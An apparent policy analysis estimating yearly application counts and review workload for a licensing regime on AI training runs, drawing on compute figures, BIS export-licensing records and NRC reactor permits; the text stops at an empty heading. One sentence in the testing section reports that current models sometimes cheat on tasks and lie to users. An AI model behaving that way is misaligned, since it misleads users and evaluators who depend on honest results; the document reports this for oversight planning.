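Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, but a licensing rule could count them as two. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI puts R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference of 7 × 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute DeepSeek added for R1, though much of it could come from rounding.

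| Rule | Licence for V3 | Licence for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, counting only the new run | Yes | No |
| 10^24, counting the base model's training too | Yes | Yes |
| 10^22, counting only the new run | Yes | Probably |
| New licence if added training exceeds a third of the original | Yes | No |

The last row applies the European Union's test for when a modified model becomes a new one. If DeepSeek had to apply separately for each stage of R1's post-training, or for later updates, the total would exceed two under some of these rules.

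OpenAI's releases show the same effect on a larger scale. Epoch AI lists 12 releases and announcements between spring 2024 and spring 2025 that seem to be built on four base models: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the video model Sora Turbo. It assumes that the reasoning models, such as o1, added between 1 and 30 per cent of their base model's compute, and that GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a 10^25 FLOP threshold that counted only new compute, OpenAI would probably have needed two or three licences. If the base model's training counted as well, every version of the full-size GPT-4o would have needed one, for a total of eight or nine.

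Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used to train a model, and doubts that this wording covers reasoning models unless officials stretch its meaning. He also expects many more companies to produce leading models if progress no longer comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. This has not clearly happened at high thresholds, since the companies with the most chips are also the ones that have scaled up post-training. His expectation fits low thresholds better, because a rule that counted the base model's compute would require anyone who fine-tuned a large open model to get a licence, even if the fine-tuning cost a few hundred dollars.

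Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* also describes several later stages, including further training on 100 billion tokens to let the model handle longer documents, followed by training on reasoning. The long-document stage took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^22 threshold, but a cumulative rule would have required approval for it because the base model had already exceeded the threshold.

### How laboratories divide their computing power

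Large AI companies rarely publish their training logs, so the evidence on their unreleased runs comes from their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

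| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI must have done far fewer than nine unreleased runs for each released model, which is about the number it would have done if it had spent all of the other 90 per cent on runs as large as its final ones. Denain and Wu explain that this money also pays for small experiments and synthetic data. Developers produce synthetic data by running existing models, which needs no training licence. Experiments also leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. At the $170 million rental price used earlier, MiniMax's entire research budget would not have paid for one run of 10^26 operations, and Z.ai's would have paid for just one.

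A company's research can grow while its flagship training runs shrink. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's training run was smaller, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator that forecast its workload from the size of flagship models would have expected a decrease that year, when its workload might have increased.

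Dean (2025) gives a fuller breakdown in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. His best guess is that OpenAI used 40 per cent of its computing in 2024 for training runs, 20 per cent for synthetic data and 4 per cent for research experiments. According to Epoch AI's figures, final runs made up about 7 per cent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. Both can be right only if most of the computing in Dean's training category went to runs that led to no release. Otherwise, his share for experiments is much too low. The difference matters to a licensing office because a few large abandoned runs would each need a licence at a threshold of 10^26 operations, while thousands of small experiments would need none.

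### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now propose a change to a training method, write the code, start the training run and use the result to choose the next one. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents submitted trials to a computing cluster, and in two of the three tasks each trial received eight H100s. In the third, a small image-recognition task, the agents submitted 97 trials that used less than ten chip-hours in total. Eight H100s would need about 36 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so agents working at this scale add many runs but no licence applications.

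Ordinary academic work can also involve many tiny runs. The main experiment in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) consisted of 2,160 runs and took 260 to 415 chip-hours. Even on H100s, the runs would have used less than 10^21 FLOP in total.

A search made up of many training runs can exceed a compute threshold even if no single run does. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated system that runs five parallel searches for better model designs. The system tests most candidates on small amounts of data and fully trains only those that pass the earlier tests. For language-model pretraining, one complete search used thousands of chip-hours. An H100 performs about 10^22 FLOP in 7,000 hours, so the whole search may have been large enough for MIRI's approval tier, although each candidate was far below it.

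Agents would affect the number of applications at high thresholds only if companies gave them much more computing to use. Dean expects this to happen, and forecasts that experiments will take 35 per cent of the leading company's computing by late 2027. By his numbers, one company's experiments used about 10^26 FLOP in 2024, enough for a single run of that size, and would use more than 2 × 10^28 in 2027, enough for 200. Most of the 2027 computing would surely go to smaller runs, since the purpose of an experiment is to learn something without using much computing.

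### The upper bound set by computing power

However developers divide their work, they cannot carry out more runs above a threshold than their chips allow:

maximum runs per year = total training FLOP per year ÷ threshold.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second (40 per cent of full speed), performs about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

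The same calculation can be applied to the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were probably in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth of 2.6 times in a year, which would raise the 16 million to about 42 million by the end of 2026.

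| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Runs at 10^26 | At 10^25 | At 10^24 | At 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 | 126 | 1,260 | 126,000 |
| 16 million (world, end of 2025) | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 42 million (world, end of 2026) | 5,200 | 52,000 | 520,000 | 52 million |

These bounds could double if every developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that chips process about twice as fast as the 16-bit format assumed here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed and reports that the leading laboratories now widely train in that format.

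The true number of runs is far lower, mainly because most chips do other work. The five developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put their combined computing power at the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for about 770 runs of 10^26 a year. OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between R&D and serving users. If the other four did the same, the limit drops to about 390. Synthetic data and small experiments take up much of the R&D computing, and a run of 5 × 10^26 counts as five runs toward the limit.

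The Moshi project used 372 chip-years, enough for about 470 training runs of exactly 10^22 FLOP, but probably only 60 to 110 of its runs exceeded that size. Even a laboratory devoted entirely to research therefore probably made fewer than a quarter of the runs that the bound allows.

Still, a regulator could not count on chip shortages to limit its workload at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, it could finish a run of that size in about two days.

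### Applicants at low thresholds

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, less than the $1.7 million calculated earlier. It also estimates that the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, rather than the 18 days calculated earlier, because it assumes the chips run at full speed. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and few would, because a run of that size costs $17,000.

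Many small organisations, such as Kyutai and Hugging Face, would cross the threshold on purpose, as would national laboratories. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Its playbook also describes ordinary businesses with good reasons to train their own models, including those that use highly specialised vocabulary and those in regulated industries that must know exactly what data went into a model.

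Some applicants might not think of themselves as AI developers. Epoch AI notes that Instagram chooses posts for its users with large models built on the same design as language models, and that by outside estimates about half of Meta's computing went to such recommendation systems in mid-2025. Models for biology, robotics and image generation also use a good deal of the world's AI computing. A rule based only on FLOP would cover all of these models, so an office that had planned for language models could also have to license advertising software.

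### The unit of the licence

A statute could require a licence for each run, for all the runs behind one model, or for a developer's whole programme for a year. At a threshold of 10^22, Moshi would have needed dozens of applications if licensed by run, but only one if licensed by model or by programme. A model licence could cover SmolLM3's restart and DeepSeek's work on both V3 and R1, provided the developer described the later stages in advance.

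Developers often cannot specify a year's runs in advance, because they choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the computing for Kyutai's Moshi model went to design and tuning, including directions that Kyutai later dropped. A licence for a year's programme would therefore need either broad terms or frequent amendments. If the regulator had to decide on each amendment, much of the caseload would return as amendment requests. The regulator would save more work by setting limits on size and method and letting the developer run any experiment within them.

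Licensing single runs also gives developers a reason to split them. A company could stop a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 9 × 10^23, save the model and resume training as a new run, so that both parts fall below the 10^24 threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up all the training behind a model, which would also bring fine-tuners of open models under the licensing rules. A sensible compromise would be to add up a developer's own training but exempt small additions to a model that someone else had trained, although companies could still avoid the rules by splitting the work between affiliates.

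### How a halt would change demand

A ban on the largest runs would free their chips for other uses. The largest known run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 500 runs of 10^24 FLOP or 50,000 of 10^22. If developers moved even a small part of that computing into MIRI's approval tier, the number of applications could rise steeply just as the treaty came into force. Developers would also have a reason to plan runs just below the ban threshold, and reviewers would want to examine those runs most carefully.

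Only a small part is likely to move. A company gains little by spending a million dollars on a new model that is weaker than ones it can already use, some of them free. Most of the freed chips would probably go to serving existing models, for which demand has exceeded supply. The MIRI draft's research restrictions would also largely stop the kind of experiments that made up most of Moshi's runs. The remaining applicants would mostly be organisations that want a specialised model and are content with a known recipe, as Hugging Face was with SmolLM3.

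Fine-tuning is harder to predict. If the halt counted only new computing, developers might turn to post-training existing large models, and each substantial round would need approval. If it also counted the base model's computing, any further training of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed 10^24 FLOP and be illegal.

### Estimated yearly applications

An estimate of the number of runs above 10^26 can start from the developers able to afford them and the number of models they release. In November 2025, Epoch AI was testing GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus (Epoch AI, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested models including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Outsiders do not know which of these models needed a new run above 10^26. Three such runs a year for each developer is a reasonable middle assumption.

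| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers training at 10^26 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Releases a year that need such a run, per developer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Runs above 10^26 per release | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Applications a year | 15 | 45 | 120 |

The middle case implies 18 releases, within the 10 to 20 new models expected for 2026. If their final runs averaged 2 × 10^26 FLOP, they would use about 9 per cent of the five largest developers' R&D computing at its end-2025 level. That is close to the share Denain and Wu found for OpenAI. The number of runs per release is the weakest assumption, because no laboratory of this size has published its logs.

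In the Moshi records, the shares of computing that went to runs of different sizes imply about three and a half times as many runs for each tenfold reduction in size. The middle column below applies that ratio to the 45 runs at 10^26 to estimate the number at lower thresholds. The low column uses a ratio of 2.5, which allows for little more than one run per released model at 10^22, and the high column uses 5. The runs in the high case would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than the five companies' R&D computing at the end of 2025 but possible with the chips added since.

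Under a halt, the low estimate assumes 200 released models a year in MIRI's approval tier, with two training runs each, as with SmolLM3. The middle estimate assumes 350 models with about six runs each. The high estimate assumes that 1 per cent of the computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025 goes to runs averaging 10^23 operations.

All the figures are rough estimates for 2026 and 2027, not published counts. They cover the whole world, on the assumption that every run needs a separate licence and that only the computing in that run is counted. Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so an American regulator might receive about three-quarters of the applications.

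| Threshold (FLOP) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 15 | 45 | 120 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 160 | 600 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 550 | 3,000 |
| 10^22 | 600 | 7,000 | 75,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24, with larger runs banned | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

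## The export licensing caseload of the Bureau of Industry and Security

A licensing office for training runs might receive anywhere from 15 to 75,000 applications a year, depending mostly on the threshold. BIS, whose caseload falls within that range, processed about 30,500 export licence applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Its record gives a rough idea of how many decisions a few hundred officials can make in a year, and shows that applicants can wait months for a decision that takes little staff time.

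### One application from receipt to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell a factory in Malaysia a chip-inspection machine that is on the list of goods that need a licence. The company files an electronic application naming the machine, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, when it screens the parties against its watch lists and decides whether other departments should see the case. It can also return the application without action if, for example, information is missing or the sale needs no licence.

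If BIS refers the case, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each have 30 days to recommend approving, denying or returning the application. Defense might agree to the sale only if the licence forbids the factory from moving the machine to China. The departments can decline to review types of application that do not concern them, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

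When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair has 14 days to decide. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which has 11 days to decide. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a board of cabinet members, which also has 11 days, and then five more to take the case to the president. Together with the initial periods of nine and 30 days, these steps add up to 90 days, the limit for deciding an application or referring it to the president.

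The regulations allow the review clock to stop in only a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for an applicant to answer a question, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Checking a buyer abroad before approval can also stop the clock, but BIS rarely does this. It completed 54 such checks in fiscal 2025, about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar 2025, and 1,786 checks after goods had shipped. For nearly all applications, then, officials decide from documents and intelligence, and inspect a small sample of shipments later.

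Some of the departments' work comes from poor access to information. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments read them in Defense's classified system. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third system, which few officials outside the bureau can open. Energy officials told GAO they do not always know that a report on a buyer exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information during disputes. Such a case goes to committee even though the department may have no real objection to the sale.

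The departments also dispute licence conditions. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. It told GAO that since 2023 it has escalated such disagreements instead of deleting conditions itself, which protects the other departments' role but lengthens the process.

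### Applications and staff

BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, an increase of 53 per cent. Over nearly the same period, funded positions in Export Administration, the side of the bureau that handles licensing, rose from 217 to 218. The whole bureau grew from 403 positions to 585. Of the new positions, 104 went to an office that looks for foreign threats in communications technology, and 76 went to export enforcement.

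| Year | Applications processed | Licensing-side positions | Applications per position | Hours per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 24,782 | 217 | 114 | 13.1 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 218 | 174 | 8.6 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 218 | 140 | 10.7 |

The last column is 1,500 productive hours divided by the number of applications per position. The position count in the 2023 row is for fiscal 2024, and the 2025 row uses the same count, on the assumption that it has not changed since.

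The estimate of under nine hours per application is rough and could be too high or too low. Many people in Export Administration write regulations, work with foreign governments or answer other requests from exporters instead of reviewing licences. In fiscal 2023 the bureau classified 3,700 products and made 3,411 rulings on whether a particular transaction needed a licence. If only half of the 218 positions had worked on licence applications, each reviewer would have handled about 350 a year, at 4.3 hours each. Vacancies would reduce the hours further, since about 9 per cent of the bureau's positions were empty at the end of fiscal 2024.

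The calculation also leaves out reviewers at Defense, Energy and State. Up to four departments may read a referred application, and officials told GAO that drafting a licence condition takes considerable effort. If the other departments together spent as much time as BIS, the average would double to about 17 hours. Four to 17 hours of government time per application seems a fair range.

BIS cannot narrow that range because it does not track how long its tasks take. GAO found that the bureau counts applications, classifications and inspections, but not the time or staff each one requires. BIS estimated task times in 2016, in an assessment meant to guide its budgets from fiscal 2018 to 2022. Its budget requests for those years never mentioned the assessment, and the employees who worked on it have since left.

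BIS still has no long-term workforce plan. Officials told GAO that an unstable budget discourages them from forecasting more than a year ahead. In March 2024, BIS argued in a document for more technical experts and enforcement staff and cited a staffing model, but it did not give GAO the model. The Commerce Department has agreed to develop a long-term plan. An office for licensing training runs would do better to have its reviewers record their hours from the first application, because an average calculated from BIS's totals combines routine renewals with cases that three departments worked on for months.

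### Why the wait grew

The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in calendar 2025. More applications cannot explain the increase, because BIS processed about a fifth fewer in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. Even the higher estimate of 17 hours' work per application is two or three working days for one person, so an application spends most of the 62 days waiting for someone to act on it.

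BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit, and that it stayed close to the 2024 average despite a 43-day government shutdown late in 2025. It also says it has ended the Biden administration's practice of "rubber-stamping" applications. As evidence, it cites licences for exports to companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. The previous administration granted more than 2,100 of these licences, mostly for exports to the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

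Exporters of advanced technology describe a much slower process. Between January and March 2026, CSIS surveyed companies through three trade associations, two of them for the chip industry, and received 31 substantive responses. Of those that answered the timing question, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days, including 33 per cent that reported averages between 300 and 390 days. Only 22 per cent reported averages within the 90-day limit.

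CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and that the associations' members have an interest in faster licensing. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large companies. CSIS could not verify the waiting times they reported. The survey is reasonable evidence that some major chip exporters face very long waits, but it provides little information about a typical applicant.

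Both accounts could be accurate. If a tenth of applications took 250 days and the rest took 41, the overall average would be 62 days, and most exporters would notice little change from 2023. An average of completed cases also omits pending applications, so a bureau that decided its easy cases quickly and left the hard ones undecided could report a low average for some time.

The shutdown explains little of the increase, and the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. If applications arrive evenly and normally take 60 days each, stopping all work for 43 days would delay those already under review by 43 days and those that arrive during the shutdown by about three weeks on average. That would add about ten days to the year's average. The real effect was probably smaller, because BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews, and cases still undecided in December would not count towards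 the 2025 average.

That timing also makes it less likely that the present leadership caused the rise in the average. Of the 24 days added since fiscal 2023, 22 had been added by 2024, under the previous administration. The comparison would be misleading if BIS had changed its method in between, for instance by including days when the clock was stopped. The current leadership also has a reason to prefer a high figure for 2024. But unless the 2024 figure is badly wrong, most of the increase came before the changes of 2025.

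Stricter treatment of the Entity List would not have raised the average much either. The 2,100 licences come to about 525 a year over four years, or 1.4 per cent of the fiscal 2023 caseload. If 525 applications had each waited an extra 300 days in 2025, the average would have risen by about five days. Stricter review could have raised it more only if it had reached well beyond listed companies.

Several respondents to the CSIS survey reported that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage while officials waited for policy guidance from BIS's leadership. Companies that named China as a primary export market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, although there were only seven companies in the second group. CSIS notes that exports to China may raise harder security questions, which could account for part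 of the difference. However, reviewers have mostly finished their work by the final stage, so hiring more of them would not speed up applications that are waiting for a senior official's decision.

A staff shortage probably also contributes. Respondents complained that BIS took a long time to assign licensing officers and had too few with semiconductor expertise. GAO counted 52 vacancies across the bureau at the end of fiscal 2024, so its figure does not reflect any departures in 2025. A general shortage would slow licences for every destination, which fits the long waits reported by companies that do not mainly sell to China.

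Harder cases best explain the increase before 2025. BIS told GAO that its workload had grown because of new controls on Russia, closer scrutiny of exports to China, and responsibility for certain firearms, taken over from the State Department in 2020. Such cases are more likely to divide the departments and go to committee. The timing does not fit perfectly, since the Russian controls began in 2022 and the average was still 38 days in fiscal 2023. Difficult cases still probably account for much of the rise in the official average, while decisions held up by the leadership account for many of the longest waits that chip companies report.

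Other countries' records suggest that long waits can be avoided. Respondents told CSIS that most allied governments finish their reviews within 60 days. The United Kingdom, which also consults several departments, has long aimed to decide 70 per cent of applications for standard individual licences within 20 working days (about four weeks) and 99 per cent within 60 working days (about 12 weeks). BIS's 2023 average of 38 days falls between those two limits, but a wait of 180 days would exceed the longer one by more than three months.

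### New rules in 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on selling certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. Similarly, a regulator known to refuse nearly every large training run would soon receive few applications for them.

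Applications under the January rule also require more than an ordinary export form. The exporter must provide data showing that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and must keep total shipments of the product to China and Macau to no more than half its American shipments. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The exporter must describe how the buyer will keep unauthorised users out, and list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

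BIS estimates that filling in its application form takes 29.7 minutes, which almost certainly doesn't include gathering all this evidence. The estimate also conflicts with the rule's total, since 100 applications at that rate would take 49.5 hours, but the rule adds only 28.3. Agencies produce such figures to comply with a law on federal paperwork, and they are a poor basis for estimating the work of applying for a training-run licence, and even less suitable for estimating the work of reviewing an application.

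In November BIS came closer to regulating training itself. Until then, American export controls covered shipping a chip to a foreign data centre but generally not renting its computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces this position to an opinion that BIS issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on American chips that it would have needed a licence to import.

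BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. BIS will review these applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

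The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, which allows nine or ten such runs a year.

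A licence under the November rule covers chips and customers rather than individual training runs. One approval could allow a Chinese customer to carry out many runs without BIS deciding on each one. This keeps the caseload down, but officials learn less about what the customer is training. The threshold can also apply to several linked data centres combined, so reviewers may have to work out whether an operator's sites function as one.

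The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a security threat. A licensing rule for training runs could also exempt recommender systems like Meta's.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Data centres that already provided enough computing power to the affected customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February, to continue, so their applications will arrive close together. A law on training runs would produce a similar rush if it applied to runs already under way.

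The licensing officers who apply the rule may not have shaped it. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. Officers may have to decide what its less precise terms mean as cases come in, which tends to slow the first applications under any new regime.

Another change could take effect even sooner. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that would extend its controls to companies owned by certain listed organisations, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, exporters will need licences to supply some buyers they can supply without one today, and the bureau's caseload could grow even if American companies sell the same products.

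Recent staffing news mostly concerns enforcement. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026, which continues the pattern of the previous decade, when enforcement gained 76 positions and licensing one. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. However, BIS reports answering 35,516 phone calls and emails from exporters in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Some of that increase may come from companies asking about the status of their applications, and only 8 per cent of CSIS's respondents called the bureau "very responsive".

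### What carries over to training runs

BIS's average of nine hours depends on its cases being similar to one another. Most involve familiar kinds of goods, and many involve buyers that its officers have seen before. Reviewers look up earlier licences to see what the government decided, which is how Defense officials discovered that BIS had removed their conditions. Officers also start with a list of controlled goods and a published policy for the destination. For the Malaysian sale, much of the work is confirming that the machine, the factory and the stated use match cases the government has already approved.

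The regulator would have few such shortcuts when reviewing a run of 10^26 FLOP. There might be about 45 a year worldwide, and many would use methods or produce abilities that the regulator had never assessed. Past applications from the same developer would help it assess the developer's security and management, but would help much less in assessing what the new model might be able to do. The closest part of BIS's caseload is the 100 or so applications a year that it expected under the January chip rule. They are similar in number, come from a small group of large companies and raise new questions. But they make up only about 0.3 per cent of the bureau's caseload, so its average processing time is of almost no use in estimating how long they take.

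BIS's caseload is a better comparison for the medium-sized runs that the MIRI draft would license. The middle estimate of 2,000 applications a year is about 7 per cent of BIS's 2025 caseload, and the high estimate of 20,000 is about two-thirds of it. Once the authorities had approved a few hundred runs that used listed methods, reviewers could treat most new applications as repeats. However, the applicants would be less experienced than the companies in CSIS's survey, 94 per cent of which employed full-time export compliance staff. BIS answers more than one inquiry for every application it processes, and an office with less experienced applicants should expect more inquiries per application.

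Unlike a licence for a single training run, an export licence can also cover many shipments, and it usually lasts four years. Licence exceptions allow some controlled exports without an application. BIS makes fairly generous use of these broad permissions, which reduces its caseload. A regulator that required a separate decision for each training run would have a larger caseload than BIS would for the same amount of activity.

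BIS can also approve a sale on limited evidence because it has some chance of correcting a mistake. An official can visit the Malaysian factory a year later to see whether the machine is still there, and the bureau can refuse the next shipment. With a training run, the regulator could monitor the chips and stop the work if the developer departed from its plan, but it could not retrieve copies of the model's parameters once the developer had published them. This makes a wrong approval more serious and justifies more work before the decision.

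Licensing training runs would require referral to other departments in almost the same way, with the same delays, because no single agency knows enough about biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI training to judge a large run alone. S. 5616 would have brought officials from eight agencies into one office, which might avoid some of the trouble that BIS has with separate computer systems. Their departments could still disagree, and the office would need staff with time to resolve the disagreements. Senior officials would probably want to decide on the largest runs themselves, as they appear to do with chips for China, and an application could wait for their decision long after the technical reviewers had finished.

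## How much work the review of one training run would take

Officials spend somewhere between four and 17 hours on an average export licence application, mostly checking documents about familiar goods. A reviewer could probably check a small, routine training run in about that time. Reviewing one of the largest runs would be closer to the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. These agencies study a few cases in depth and often spend more than 10,000 hours on an application.

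### Checking the plan

Suppose a company applies to train a language model with 500 billion parameters on 67 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would complete in about 58 days. If the company has reserved the chips for 120 days, the reviewer should ask what it plans to do with the other half of the time. The reviewer can make that comparison in minutes, but confirming that the chips exist and that the reservation is genuine takes longer, because it requires the data centre's records and perhaps a visit.

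The reviewer also has to establish who the applicant is and whether it can keep its promises. TerraPower applied for a permit to build its sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, on behalf of a subsidiary that will own the plant. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), officials faced a new question about the subsidiary's technical qualifications and accepted them because of its agreements with TerraPower. AI companies could also apply for licences through new subsidiaries, and reviewers would then have to examine the parent company as well.

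To check the methods behind the 500-billion-parameter model, reviewers would compare the code and settings with those of the company's last licensed model and ask its engineers to explain each difference. Nobody can read 67 trillion tokens, so reviewers would rely on the company's description of its sources and on samples. Reading 2,000 randomly chosen documents at one a minute takes 33 hours. The sample would almost certainly include a type of material that makes up 1 per cent of the documents, but would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a type that makes up one in 10,000. Virology papers could easily be that rare, so reviewers would also need to search the data for specific subjects.

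### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Developers can forecast how accurately a large model will predict text if they train smaller models in the same way and extend the trend. The forecast is a much weaker guide to whether the model could plan a cyberattack. A reviewer can test the smaller models on dangerous tasks and see how quickly their scores rise with size, but some abilities may not appear in small models at all. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, more hours of review at this stage would achieve little.

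The NRC faces a similar problem with reactors that exist only as preliminary designs, so it reviews them in two steps, first for construction and later for operation. A construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests it, and TerraPower's subsidiary did not do so for its Kemmerer reactor. An independent advisory committee supported the Kemmerer permit but listed matters that need special attention before the reactor can operate, including protection against sodium fires and evidence that the passive cooling design works.

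A training regulator could likewise approve a run based on a plan and review the model again before release. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but a company's staff could misuse a newly trained model, or thieves could steal it, before the second review. The regulator would therefore need at least a rough judgement of the model's abilities before training starts.

### Security, conditions and monitoring

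Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the benefit of the whole training run. A security reviewer would examine who can reach the files, how the company vets its staff, and how it would detect large transfers of data out of its network. Most of these arrangements belong to the company or the data centre and stay the same from one run to the next, so the regulator could assess them once and then check only the changes. It would probably want help from other departments, as the NRC did when it consulted the Department of Homeland Security about the Kemmerer site's vulnerability to terrorist attack.

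A licence might limit the total compute, require pauses for testing, or forbid the company from publishing the parameters. Every condition creates later work, because someone has to check that the company complies. While reviewing the Kemmerer application, NRC staff also reviewed 13 of TerraPower's technical reports and set limits or conditions on how the company could use them. They then had to confirm that the application met those limits and conditions or that it could meet them later, at the operating licence stage.

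To monitor training under the MIRI draft, inspectors would first work out whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one. Once they know a licensed run is under way, checking it for an hour each working day for a month would take about 20 hours. A full-time inspector assigned to a 100-day run would spend about 400 hours on it.

### Testing the finished model

Testers usually combine automated question sets, longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from it. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users. Testers therefore can't rely on a good score alone and also need to read through what the model did.

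The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a non-profit evaluator, already test leading models, sometimes before release. Their staff hours per model would be the best evidence of how much work testing takes. The figure used below is instead an assumption of about 1,700 hours, based on a team of ten working for six weeks. Three people working for two weeks would spend about 170 hours, while 20 people working for eight weeks would spend 4,600. Testing time is therefore the least certain part of the estimate for a full review.

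### Reactor permits

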